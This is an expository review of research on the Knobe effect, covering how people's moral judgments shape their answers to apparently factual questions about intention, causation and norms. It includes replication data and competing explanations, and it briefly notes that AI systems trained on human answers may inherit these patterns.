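# How Moral Judgments Shape Answers to Factual Questions: Intention, Cause and the True Self

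## How a factual question can receive an answer that depends on values

Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have collected evidence that people's answers to some factual questions depend on their moral opinion of the case. Researchers give people a story and ask whether someone did a thing intentionally, what caused an accident or what a person is really like, and the answers shift when the act in the story changes from good to bad. Many AI systems now learn to answer questions from answers that people gave or approved, so their factual answers may also depend on people's values. This possibility applies to ordinary chatbots and to a "reporter", a component that researchers would train to answer people's questions from what another AI model internally represents about the world.

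The evidence conflicts with a common view in cognitive science that people work out causes and mental states much as a scientist would, and form their moral opinions separately. The Yale philosopher Joshua Knobe reviewed the evidence in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010) and concluded that moral considerations are part of the basic capacities people use to understand one another. He noted that defenders of the scientific view know that people misread tables of frequencies and treat whatever catches their eye as the cause. They claim only that the underlying capacity is scientific and that other factors interfere with its use. Evidence that moral judgments influence people's answers therefore does not refute their view, and much of the dispute is about whether moral considerations are part of the capacity or interfere with it from outside.

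### Describing, evaluating and classifying

One of the stories in Knobe's review comes from a 2008 study he ran with Cushman and Sinnott-Armstrong. An unconscious homeless man is in an emergency room. His organs have stopped working, and a nurse has put him on a respirator, which would keep him alive for a week or two, but he would never wake. Dr. Bennett disconnects him, and he quickly dies.

A descriptive judgment concerns what is or was the case, for example that the man died soon after Dr. Bennett disconnected the respirator. An evaluative judgment concerns whether something is good or bad, right or wrong, for example that Dr. Bennett acted wrongly. A classification judgment places a case under a word or concept, for example that Dr. Bennett ended the man's life rather than allowing it to end. Two witnesses could agree about every event in the room and still disagree about this last judgment,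 even though it has the grammar of a description and most people would treat it as a statement of fact. The experiments on values and factual answers are mostly about classification judgments.

Unsurprisingly, people's values affect how they apply some words. Philosophers call "cruel" and "selfish" thick terms because they both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with "bad", which describes very little. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the agent also gives herself a certain priority over others. Philosophers dispute whether the evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning or only of how people use it, but on either view people's values affect what they call cruel.

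"Caused", "intentionally" and "allowed" look neutral compared with a word like "cruel". An insurance assessor who writes that hail caused a dent is not making a moral judgment. Someone who asks an AI system whether a punishment was cruel can expect a moral view in the answer, but someone who asks what caused a fire probably doesn't expect one and would have no reason to look for it.

### Two stories that differ in one respect

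Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short story and answer a question about it. The relevant experiments vary the story's valence, meaning whether the person judging an act or outcome sees it as good or bad. The experimenter writes two versions that match in every stated fact except the one that changes the valence. In the best-known pair, a company chairman knowingly harms the environment in one version and knowingly helps it in the other. Each reader gets only one version, chosen at random, so readers can't notice what changed and make a second answer consistent with their first. The experimenter then compares the two groups' answers, which are often given on a scale from 1 to 7.

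In the hospital story, the experimenters varied what Dr. Bennett thinks. In one version he wants the man to die with dignity and without the machine. In the other he thinks that "this bum" deserves to die and is wasting his time and resources. In both versions he does the same thing and hopes that it will bring about the man's death. Readers of the first version tended to say that he allowed the man's life to end, while readers of the second tended to say that he ended it. Knobe gives the averages as 3.0 and 4.6 on the seven-point scale, neither of them close to an end. The 1.6-point gap could come from a few readers with very different answers or from many with slightly different ones, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which.

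The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* explains that an experimenter who assigns people to conditions at random can draw conclusions about causes that are harder to draw from observation. If the groups are large enough, the only systematic difference between them is the version they read, so the altered words must have caused the difference in their answers. But the comparison does not show whether the words affected the answers through the readers' moral opinions, or which group answered correctly.

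The hospital story illustrates the first of these gaps. Dr. Bennett is compassionate in one version and contemptuous in the other, which gives readers grounds for different moral judgments but also changes the facts about his mind. A partial check is to compare readers of the same version. Among those who read the compassionate version, people who thought euthanasia generally wrong were less inclined to say that Dr. Bennett "allowed" the death. The text cannot explain this difference, since they all read the same words. However, experimenters cannot randomly assign opinions on euthanasia, so its opponents may also differ from other readers in other ways.

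### Norms, and what breaking one reveals

Researchers often describe the altered feature of a story in terms of norms. A norm is a standard, and there are three kinds. A statistical norm concerns what is usual. Forests normally contain dry leaves and oxygen, for example, while a lightning strike is unusual. A prescriptive norm concerns what ought to be done, such as the rule that cars stop at red lights. A functional norm concerns how a thing works when it does its job. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire violates a functional norm, though it has done nothing morally wrong. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* uses the same division.

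In real life, forbidden acts tend to be unusual too. Most drivers stop at red lights, so a story about a driver who runs one cannot by itself show whether readers respond to the violation or to its rarity. *Two types of typicality* describes a suggestion by the philosopher Julia Driver, based on this overlap, that people may name the rule-breaker as the cause because his act is rare, in which case "cause" could remain a purely descriptive word. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) instead use a single notion of a norm that combines statistical and evaluative elements. In their model, people judge causes by considering alternatives to what actually happened, and norms affect which alternatives people find relevant.

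Norms also affect what a reader can infer about someone's mind. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, give the example of a speaker wearing a black gown at a graduation ceremony. Nobody concludes that she loves black gowns, because the occasion requires one. If she wore it in a café, people would look for a reason, perhaps that she wants to look scholarly. In general, following a norm reveals little about an agent, since the norm already provides a reason for the act, but someone who knowingly breaks a norm must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh it. The bad version of a story, unlike the good version, usually involves a broken norm, so readers can infer more about the agent from it, even if every sentence about his mind is the same in both.

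Uttich and Lombrozo tested the idea by changing only the norm and keeping the act and its outcome constant. In one story, a company starts a program with a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. Half of the readers were told that the industry standard permits only programs with a risk under 5%, and the other half were told that the limit is 45%. There was no reliable difference between the groups in the first run, which had 50 readers. In a repeat with 431 readers, those told that the company had exceeded the limit rated the harm as more intentional, by 4.96 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale. Both averages are above the midpoint, probably because both groups thought environmental harm was bad whatever the standard permitted.

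Exceeding a safety limit is morally worse than respecting one, so the story does not fully separate the norm from the valence. Another of their stories comes closer to doing so. A company knowingly makes its product black, and the industry convention is dark products in one version and light products in the other. A gadget's colour is hardly a moral matter, yet across the whole experiment conventional norms had an effect comparable to that of moral norms.

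Kirfel and Phillips (2021), in *The Impact of Ignorance Beyond Causation*, varied whether the agent knew he was breaking a norm. They took 29 published effects of norm-breaking from 12 studies, covering judgments about causes, mental states, freedom and happiness. Each effect came from a pair of stories, one in which the agent keeps a norm and one in which he breaks it, and they added a third in which he breaks it unknowingly. They gave the stories to 1,554 people, and 18 of the 29 effects reappeared. Among those 18, the average difference in judgments between keeping and breaking the norm was 1.39 standard deviations when the agent knew he was breaking it and 0.43 when he did not.

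The average of 1.39 overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the 11 effects that failed to replicate. Kirfel and Phillips had reworded some of the stories to fit the third version, so these failures do not count heavily against the original studies. The drop to 0.43 is more informative, though it has at least two explanations. An agent who does not know that he is breaking a norm reveals nothing about his attitude to it, and he also deserves less blame.

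### Four accounts of the difference

To answer a question about a story, a reader has to picture the events, judge them, understand the question and choose a response. Values could affect any of these steps. Four accounts of the difference in answers place the effect at different steps, and each has different implications for whether the answers are true.

On the competence account, values are part of the ordinary concept, so an answer that depends on them uses the word correctly. Someone who has mastered "intentionally" and is thinking clearly will still apply it to a bad side effect and withhold it from a good one. Both answers are then true, and a system that gave the same answer to both stories would be misusing the word. A drawback is that the truth of an apparently factual claim depends on whether something is bad, and the account does not determine whose values count when people disagree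 about that.

The bias account holds that the concept itself is value-free and that blame, or another evaluation, distorts how people apply it. Knobe compares this to a man who learns that an acquaintance has slept with his girlfriend and decides that the acquaintance's poetry was never any good, although his standards for poetry have nothing to do with sex. If this account is right and the two versions match in every relevant fact, both call for the same answer, so when most readers say yes to one and no to the other, one of those majorities is wrong. The difference between the groups does not show which. The readers of the good version could be the ones in error, even though it is the readers of the bad version who have someone to blame. A system that learned from either majority might therefore learn a mistake.

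According to the pragmatic account, people believe the value-free answer but choose words that express blame or avoid excusing the agent. Similarly, a man might tick "no" when a questionnaire asks whether his building has a bathroom, because its only bathroom has been out of use for years and he assumes the questioner wants one that works. His answer is literally false, though he knows the bathroom exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting pattern of answers as rational, though misleading. It could well mislead a system that learns from the answers without learning the assumptions behind them.

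On the non-moral account, people answer differently because the good and bad versions of a story also differ in some descriptive fact. Readers may infer this fact, for instance that the agent saw the harm as acceptable for the sake of his goal, or that he stopped to deliberate before breaking a norm. Uttich and Lombrozo call the influence of moral judgment on such answers "evidential, not constitutive". Both answers can then be true even though the concept is value-free, provided that the inference is sound. The inference may be unsound outside a story, since a real official who breaks a rule may never have heard of it. A system that has better evidence than the reader about the agent's mind would do well to use it, and its answers might then differ less between good and bad cases than people's do.

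"Cause" may need separate treatment. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* discusses the possibility that the word is ambiguous and sometimes means "is morally responsible for". People who answer in that sense make no error about causation, but they are answering a different question from the one a fire investigator would ask.

A difference between two averages is consistent with all four accounts, so researchers need further experiments to choose among them. Knobe proceeds by elimination. If blame or a concern about wording produced the effect, removing that factor should make the effect disappear. By 2010 he knew of no experiment in which this had happened, and he took the competence account to be the best guess. *Competence* (2010), a commentary on his article in the same journal, objects that distinguishing a competence from an error in using it requires other kinds of evidence.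 The objection seems right as far as it goes, because several distorting factors could operate together, and the effect would then survive the removal of any one of them. Knobe grants this possibility but thinks it more promising to look elsewhere.

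## The chairman who harmed or helped the environment

When Knobe wrote the chairman story, philosophers were already arguing about side effects, meaning results that an agent foresees but does not aim at. Alfred Mele had claimed in 2001 that it is always incorrect to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally, while Michael Bratman thought it was sometimes correct. Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded in 1997 that ordinary speakers call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) called that conclusion too hasty. He now thought that whether people regard a side effect as intentional depends on whether they think it is good or bad.

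He tested the idea on 78 people in a Manhattan park, each of whom read one of two stories. In the harm version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. In the help version, the program will help the environment instead. The chairman is equally indifferent, and the environment benefits. Readers rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had intentionally harmed or helped the environment.

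Of the people who read the harm version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help version, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally, which leaves 23% who said that he did. Even with only about forty readers in each group, a gap of 59 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the estimate is rough, and the true gap among such people could easily have been 45 points or 75.

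Knobe worried that the result might depend on how people think about corporations and pollution, so he wrote a second pair of stories about the army. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to send his squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harm version, this moves the men into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the help version, it takes them out of the line of fire, and they survive. In both versions, the lieutenant knows what will happen, says he doesn't care about the soldiers and wants only to take the hill. Among 42 new readers, 77% of the harm group said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, and 70% of the help group said he did not intentionally take them out of it.

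Readers of the two harm stories gave an average of 4.8 points of blame, while readers of the two help stories gave only 1.4 points of praise. These ratings correlated with the answers about intention at .53, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Knobe suggested that people's greater readiness to blame than to praise might explain the difference in their answers about intention. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because he calculated it across the harm and help stories combined. The harm stories produced both higher ratings and more "intentional" answers, so the two would correlate even if, among readers of the same story, those who blamed the agent more were no more likely to say that he acted intentionally.

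The two chairman stories, which Knobe described as almost exactly the same apart from the words "harm" and "help", also use different conjunctions. In one, the program will increase profits "but" harm the environment, and in the other it will increase profits "and" help the environment. The "but" makes the harm sound like an objection, so the chairman in that story seems to overrule his colleague, while the other chairman has nothing to overrule. Lymer and Blomberg make a broader complaint of this kind in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*. They argue that the stories people read differ significantly from the abstract summary Knobe uses to interpret his results, in which a chairman believes that a program will make money and also produce "some other effect x". A theory that fits the summary may therefore leave out something that readers noticed in the conversation.

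### A random sample of Germany

People in a Manhattan park may not be typical of everyone who uses the word "intentionally". In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) point out that all earlier studies of the chairman used convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit. They put the story to a random sample of people in private households in Germany through the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running national survey. In the 2023 wave, 2,347 people answered the questions, and the analysis covers the 2,295 for whom the researchers had enough background information.

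The researchers chose people at random from the German population, so they can generalise their results to Germany as a whole. They also assigned people at random to the two versions, 1,152 to the harm version and 1,143 to the help version. They then compared the two groups on about twenty characteristics, such as age, income and personality. Only the share of people without children at home differed reliably, and chance would produce about one such difference in that many comparisons.

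The German text was slightly shorter than Knobe's because the survey had a word limit, but it kept his "but" and "and". In the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment. In the help version, 7.5% said he intentionally helped it, a gap of 83 points with a margin of error of just over two points either way. On a scale from 1 (none at all) to 6, the average blame was 5.18 and the average praise 2.44. An AI system that gave the majority answer to each question would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, and about nine in ten Germans would agree with each answer.

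No earlier study of the original story had found a higher share of "intentional" answers for the harm, and only one had found a lower share for the help. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger than people had recognised, though they warn against reading too much into comparisons between studies. The surveys took place at different times, in different languages and with slightly different wording, and about half of the older estimates are so imprecise that they are statistically compatible with the German one. Cultures may also differ, since the few German studies agree with one another better than the many American ones do. The new figures are good estimates for Germany, but they don't show that Knobe's figures for New York were too low.

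With a sample this large, we can also compare people who read the same version. In the harm version, those who said that the chairman acted intentionally gave him 5.34 points of blame on average, and the 110 people who said that he didn't gave him 3.70. In the help version, the corresponding averages for praise were 3.90 and 2.32. So blame and judgments of intention are correlated even among people who read the same words, which Knobe's correlation could not show because it pooled the two versions. It is still unclear which affects which. The questionnaire asked about blame first, and some people may have chosen their answer about intention to fit. Those who said that the harm was not intentional still gave the chairman a fair amount of blame, so many of them evidently thought he was at fault anyway.

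### Who gives the other answer

About one German in ten denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and about one in thirteen said that he helped it intentionally. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues looked for characteristics that distinguish these people from the majority. The table gives the main differences they found, in percentage points, adjusted for the other characteristics they measured. A negative figure in the last column means a weaker effect. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

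| Group and comparison | Calls the harm intentional | Calls the help intentional | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants, against natives | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| Managers, against non-managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Members of a religious community, against non-members | −5.3 | +1.8* | −7.1 |
| People with children under nine, against people without children | −1.4* | +11.6 | −13.0 |
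| Women, against men | +2.5* | −2.2* | +4.7* |

First-generation immigrants differ most, though the gap between the two versions is still more than 60 points among them. Second-generation immigrants answered much as natives did. The researchers suggest that moral norms or language skills may change as people settle in. The language explanation fits the figures fairly well, because people who struggle with a questionnaire in German will sometimes tick the wrong box. Such random errors pull both percentages towards 50, which lowers the figure for harm and raises the figure for help. If that is the reason, the immigrants' concept of intention could be the same as everyone else's.

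Managers' answers moved in the opposite direction on both questions. This may be because they can more easily imagine what the chairman was thinking, as the researchers propose, or because they find a story about a company easier to follow. They did not blame or praise the chairman any differently from other people, so stronger moral feelings about him probably don't explain their different answers about intention.

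The researchers call these associations "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory" because they had no firm predictions about the groups and did not correct for the number of comparisons. A stricter procedure, which discarded characteristics that were not significant at the 1% level, kept immigration, managerial position and children but dropped religion and gender. Their conclusion still lists gender as one of three characteristics that matter for the size of the effect. The evidence for this is weak in judgments of intention, although women gave the chairman clearly more blame for the harm than men did.

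Adding all the characteristics to a prediction based only on the version of the story barely improves it. They matter more in unusual combinations. For men who are first-generation immigrants, belong to a religious community and have young children, the statistical model predicts that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. For native women in managerial positions without a religious affiliation, it predicts 97% and 1%. Few people in the sample fit either description, and the researchers say the sample is too small for meaningful claims about the women managers.

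### Other countries, children and new stories

The broadest test is *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. The researchers preregistered the work, committing to the procedure and analysis before collecting data, and tested each finding on about half of their 125 samples. Only 15 of the 28 findings produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the chairman finding was one of them. According to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the difference between the two versions was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment. The increase is notable because effects often shrink in replications.

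The same project repeated another study about intention, with a different outcome. In 2009, 44 people had rated a director's behaviour as more intentional when he encouraged gay men to kiss than when he encouraged kissing in general, by an average of 4.36 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. Among 7,117 new readers, the averages were 3.48 and 3.51. Perhaps most of the new readers saw nothing wrong with either kind of kissing, in which case the change in wording would not have changed their moral judgment of the director's act.

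*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early literature, cites Leslie, Knobe and Cohen's study of young children as a replication in a different age group, and Knobe and Burra's study of Hindi speakers as a replication in another culture. But Knobe and Burra's participants were students in South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale, so their answers are better evidence that the effect persists in Hindi translation than that it occurs among people in India.

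In *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh (2025) concluded that none of his 16 new stories replicated Knobe's asymmetry. He gave the stories to 416 Iranian university students, 26 per story. In each one, a colonel at the front chooses a battle plan in order to stay alive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill enemies he hates. The plan also has a side effect to which he is indifferent: either he or his comrades win a medal or lose their honour. The students said whether he had brought about this side effect intentionally.

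His own figures point to a different conclusion. He tested the students' answers against the percentages that Knobe found in 2003 and found that the Iranian percentages were different. He did not test the difference between harm and help among the students, which is what matters for the effect, but his table of results makes this possible. Across the eight harm stories, 105 of 208 students, or 50%, called the side effect intentional, compared with 73 of 208, or 35%, across the eight help stories. A difference of that size would occur by chance less than once in 500 such studies.

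Each story about a medal also has a counterpart about lost honour, with the same purpose and the same people affected. In seven of these eight pairs, more students called the lost honour intentional than the medal, and in the eighth the numbers were equal. With only 26 students per story, a 15-point difference could not be reliably detected in a single pair, so someone looking at the stories one by one might miss it. The test statistics in the article do not quite match the counts in the table, so some caution is needed. Still, the students appear to have shown the effect, though in a much weaker form.

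The stories themselves could explain much of the weakness. Readers would often not condemn the "harm" in them, because a colonel who loses his own honour has not obviously wronged anyone, and many readers will admire him if he gives it up to save his comrades. The colonel also has less control over the side effect than the chairman does. Other people award medals and decide whom to honour, so it is slightly odd to ask whether he won a medal intentionally.

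Rasouli Manesh instead emphasises culture, and suggests that people in a collectivist society are more ready to see good deeds as intentional. He may be right, but he tested only Iranian students and did not include the original chairman story. His study alone therefore can't show whether Germans would have answered the colonel stories the same way, or whether the Iranian students would have answered the chairman story as Germans do. Either test would be cheap to run. Until someone runs one, the differences between his stories and the original seem a more likely explanation than culture, because those differences are so large and because Klein and colleagues found a large effect across samples from many countries.

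### A law that it is good to break

Harming the environment is bad and also breaks a norm that most readers accept, so answers to the chairman story can't show whether people respond to the bad outcome or to the broken norm. In 2007 Knobe published a story in which it is bad to follow the norm. It is set in Nazi Germany, where a racial identification law helps the authorities find people of certain races and send them to concentration camps. The head of a small company is about to make organisational changes to increase profits. In one version he learns that the changes will violate the law's requirements, and in the other that they will fulfil them. Both times he says that he doesn't care about that and goes ahead.

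Knobe found that most readers of the first version said the man violated the law's requirements intentionally, while most readers of the second said he did not fulfil them intentionally. This is the opposite of what would happen if people called side effects intentional whenever they thought them bad, since readers presumably think it is good to violate such a law and bad to comply with it.

The readers' answers therefore followed the norm in the story rather than their considered opinion of it. The man broke a prescriptive norm that was in force, and people called the breach intentional even though they would have approved of it. This agrees with Uttich and Lombrozo's finding that a mere convention about a product's colour can affect judgments of intention. The rule "bad side effects are intentional and good ones are not" is also too simple, even if it predicts the answers well in cases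 like the chairman's, where the outcome both breaks a norm and is bad by the readers' own standards.

Readers' moral opinions may still have played some part. Breaking the law is usually wrong, and people might react negatively to lawbreaking before they consider what this particular law is for. Or they might infer that anyone who knowingly defies such a regime must have been prepared to accept the risk, which would be a conclusion about his state of mind and not a moral judgment.

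The wording of the question probably matters too. Asking whether the man "violated the requirements" describes his act by its relation to the law. An experimenter could instead ask whether he intentionally protected the people whom the law was meant to identify. Since he cared nothing for them, many readers would probably say no, as they do about the chairman who helped the environment. If so, people would judge that the same act intentionally broke the law but unintentionally protected its victims, and their answer would depend on which norm the question brought to mind.

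## Why people call the harm intentional

Researchers have compared the four accounts mainly by writing new stories for which the accounts predict different answers. Cova (2016) reviewed the results in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* and found that most proposals explain people's answers to some of the stories but not others.

### Comparing the chairman with what people expect of him

In 2006, Knobe suggested that the concept of intentional action serves to pick out what matters for praise and blame. People usually deserve blame for harm they knowingly cause, but they deserve praise for doing good only if they were aiming at it. Foreseeing a harm would then be enough to make it intentional, while a benefit would be intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it. A story by Mele and Cushman, which Cova describes, counts against this explanation. A woman has to fill in an empty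 pond next to her land to prevent a mosquito infestation. She knows this will sadden the children who play there, and she deeply regrets it. Most readers said she did not make the children sad intentionally, although she foresaw the harm as clearly as the chairman did.

Pettit and Knobe (2009), in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, therefore gave the agent's attitude a larger role. In their model, attitudes to an outcome lie on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. People call the outcome intentional if the agent's attitude is more favourable than a default, which depends on the attitude they think he ought to have. If indifference is 0, the default for harming the environment might be −2, because people expect some reluctance, and the default for helping it might be +2, because they expect some enthusiasm. Both chairmen are at 0, so people call the harm intentional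 but not the help. The woman with the pond might be at −4, below even the lower default.

Pettit and Knobe compare this to the way people describe drinks. Coffee and beer at room temperature are equally warm, but people may call the coffee cold and the beer warm, because they compare each drink with the temperature it ought to have.

The model isn't specific to the word "intentionally", so it predicts similar differences for other words that describe being for or against something. Pettit and Knobe collected earlier results on such words and ran their own experiments with philosophy students. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 for the bad and good versions of each story.

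| Statement that readers rated | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| The chairman had a desire to harm/help the environment | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| The chairman decided to harm/help the environment | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| The assistant manager advocated making the employees do more/less work | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| The assistant manager was in favour of making the employees do more/less work | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| The CEO was opposed to harming/helping the environment | 2.3 | 3.4 |

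Most of these averages are below the midpoint, so readers tended to reject many of the statements in both versions. Pettit and Knobe argue that the difference between the versions matters more than whether an answer falls above or below the midpoint. They think "intentionally" produces such a striking result only because people's answers are already near the midpoint when a side effect is neutral.

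The "opposed" statement reverses the pattern, as the model predicts. In that story, a CEO rejects a policy because it would lower profits, and the policy would also have harmed or helped the environment. But a reader who only wanted to blame the CEO might give the same answers, since opposing help for the environment sounds worse than opposing harm to it. The students who read the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they blamed him, but their averages, 3.6 and 2.7, differed in the direction that blame would predict, and 56 students are too few to rule out a real difference.

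Another of their experiments produced a result that the model does not predict. A man desperately wants to defuse a bomb in one version and to detonate it in the other. He has a one in ten million chance of guessing the code, and he presses some keys at random. Readers of both versions agreed about equally that he wanted to succeed (6.6 and 6.5). But they agreed much more strongly that he "intended" to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he "intended" to defuse it (3.8). The model concerns how favourable an attitude is, and the man's attitude is equally favourable in both versions. The doubt is about whether someone can intend to succeed with almost no chance of success. Pettit and Knobe reported the result as a gap in their hypothesis and said they expected a later experiment to refute it.

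The law in Nazi Germany is a more direct problem for the model. A decent person would want to violate the law, so the model predicts the opposite of what Knobe found. Cova reports that 81% of readers called the violation intentional, while only 30% called the fulfilment intentional. The philosopher Richard Holton proposed a rule that fits these answers better. Someone violates a norm intentionally if he does so knowingly, but he conforms to it intentionally only if it guides him, meaning that he would have acted differently if it had required something else.

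Holton's rule applies only where there is a norm, but the same asymmetry appears in a story that seems not to contain one. A chairperson starts a program that will increase profits but decrease sales in New Jersey, and she doesn't care about the sales there. Most readers said she decreased the sales intentionally. When the program increased those sales instead, most said she did not increase them intentionally.

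Cova proposes that the default can be set by morality, by a law or convention, or by what someone in the agent's position would probably want, depending on which expectation is most salient. This accounts for the chairman, the law and the New Jersey sales. But the proposal is very flexible, because a researcher who has seen the answers can usually find an expectation that would have produced them. Cova cites some independent support from experiments by Robinson, Stey and Alfano, who changed people's judgments of intention by making particular norms more or less salient. The account would be more convincing if researchers measured which expectation readers had in mind before looking at the readers' answers about intention.

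### Blame as the source of the answer

The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer argue that readers disapprove of the chairman first and then decide whether he acted intentionally, the reverse of the order we would normally expect. On their account, readers interpret his conduct in whatever way best justifies their disapproval, and they call the harm intentional because intentional harm is easier to condemn than unintentional harm. Readers have no comparable wish to praise the chairman who helped the environment, so they apply the concept of intentional action to him correctly.

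The correlation between blame and intention in the German survey fits this account, but it fits the usual order of judgment equally well.

In one version of the bias account, an emotional reaction to the chairman's character causes the distortion. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, this version is ruled out because people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region crucial for such reactions, show the same effect. The finding is less of a problem for Alicke's broader idea, because a person can conclude that the chairman deserves blame, and look for reasons to support that conclusion, without feeling angry at him.

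The answers to the New Jersey story are harder to explain by blame. Readers did not blame the chairperson for lower sales any more than they praised her for higher sales, yet they still gave different answers about intention. Wright and Bengson, who ran this version, replaced blame with the more neutral idea of responsibility, suggesting that people treat responsibility for an outcome as a sign that the agent brought it about intentionally. Cova objects that people with Asperger syndrome gave the helpful chairman a lot of praise, and so evidently held him responsible, but still showed the asymmetry.

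These results show that the asymmetry can occur without blame, but blame could still add to it when there is something to blame the agent for. The gap in the chairman stories could therefore have more than one source. A better test would keep the outcome equally bad and vary only how much blame the agent deserves for it.

### Whether people mean what they say

In 2004, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman applied the pragmatic account to the chairman's case. They argued that "no" sounds like an excuse to people who blame him for the harm, so they say "yes" even if they don't believe it. In the help version, "no" doesn't sound like an excuse.

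This account predicts that people will stop calling the harm intentional if they can condemn the chairman in some other way. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle gave readers of the harm version four descriptions, saying that he harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully, and asked which were correct and most accurate. Cova reports that 86% chose "knowingly" and only 1% chose "intentionally".

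The result is not decisive, because people can think a description is true without choosing it as the most accurate. Someone who has to choose between "square" and "rectangle" for a square will choose "square" and still believe that it is a rectangle. Cova also tried the method on a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a means to his end. Hardly anyone chose "intentionally" there either, even though most philosophical theories count means as intentional. The task therefore seems to underestimate how often people think the word applies. Similarly, the first of three studies in *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* (Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2016) indicated that the standard questions do not overestimate people's judgments of intention.

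Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, thought that earlier attempts had failed because they did not let readers condemn the chairman strongly enough. One group read the harm story and rated a long statement that he had not harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. Two other groups, one reading the harm story and the other the help story, rated only a simple denial that he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. Readers of the harm story tended to reject the simple denial, as usual, but those who rated the long statement agreed with it about as much as readers of the help story agreed with the simple denial. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had cancelled the effect.

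Their conclusion assumes that people who agreed with the long statement agreed with each part of it. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this assumption in three studies that used only the harm story. In one, 67 people ranked four statements. Two affirmed the chairman's knowledge, responsibility and blame, and two denied all three. Within each pair, one statement said he had acted intentionally and the other said he had not. The pragmatic account predicts that, of the two statements that blamed him, people would prefer the one that denied intention, but 66% ranked the one that affirmed it higher.

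In the second study, 50 people rated all four statements side by side, and another 200 rated one statement each. If people call the harm intentional only because they want to condemn it, they should do so less when they are given other ways to condemn it. The two groups' ratings were almost the same. In the last study, 54 people rated a statement that the chairman was responsible and should be blamed, and then separately rated a statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally. They still tended to agree that the harm was intentional. Nobody affirmed the blame but denied the intention, which is the combination the pragmatic account predicts.

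The separate ratings are the clearest evidence, because each answer about intention concerns a single claim. A defender of the pragmatic account could reply that people who have just condemned the chairman may feel that denying intention would partly take back the condemnation. The samples were also small and consisted of people who had responded to online advertisements for a free personality test. In the ranking study, about a third of participants preferred the statement that denied intention, a larger share than denied it when asked directly in New York or Germany. The tasks are too different for a close comparison. Concern about wording may influence some people, but the pragmatic account requires it to influence most.

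In the second study, half of the 50 people who saw all four statements agreed both with the one that called the harm intentional and with the one that said it was not intentional but still blameworthy. This is odd on any account, and carelessness probably does not fully explain it, since only 10% agreed with both complete condemnation and complete exoneration. Sytsma and colleagues suggest that the word "but" may lead people to read "intentionally" more narrowly. The chairman did not act intentionally in the narrow sense, because harming the environment was not his aim, but he did in a wider sense, because he knew what he was doing. They admit it would be surprising if people switched between the two senses from one line to the next.

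### What readers infer about the chairman's mind

The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, but readers rate his desire to harm it higher than his desire to help it. Guglielmo and Malle argued that people call the harm intentional because they think he wanted it to some extent. Uttich and Lombrozo's point about what norm-breaking reveals would explain why readers infer that desire.

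If inferred desire is the whole explanation, the asymmetry should disappear when readers ascribe equal desire to both chairmen. Guglielmo and Malle wrote a version in which the chairman is happy to help the environment. Cova reports in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* that readers rated this chairman's desire to help at 3.67, close to the 3.55 they gave for the original chairman's desire to harm. Even so, 87% called the harm intentional and 56% called the help intentional, a gap of 31 points. Desire still seems to matter a great deal, since only 23% in Knobe's experiment had said that an indifferent chairman helped intentionally, though the comparison across studies is rough.

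It is also unclear what people mean when they say that the chairman desired the harm. On Pettit and Knobe's model, the word "desire" shifts in the same way as "intentionally", so a higher rating need not reflect an inference about his motives. In 2010, Cova, Dupoux and Jacob looked for other signs of such an inference. Cova reports that people did not think the chairman who harmed the environment was more likely than the other chairman to harm it deliberately, for no further reason. They should have thought so if they had concluded that he wanted to damage the environment.

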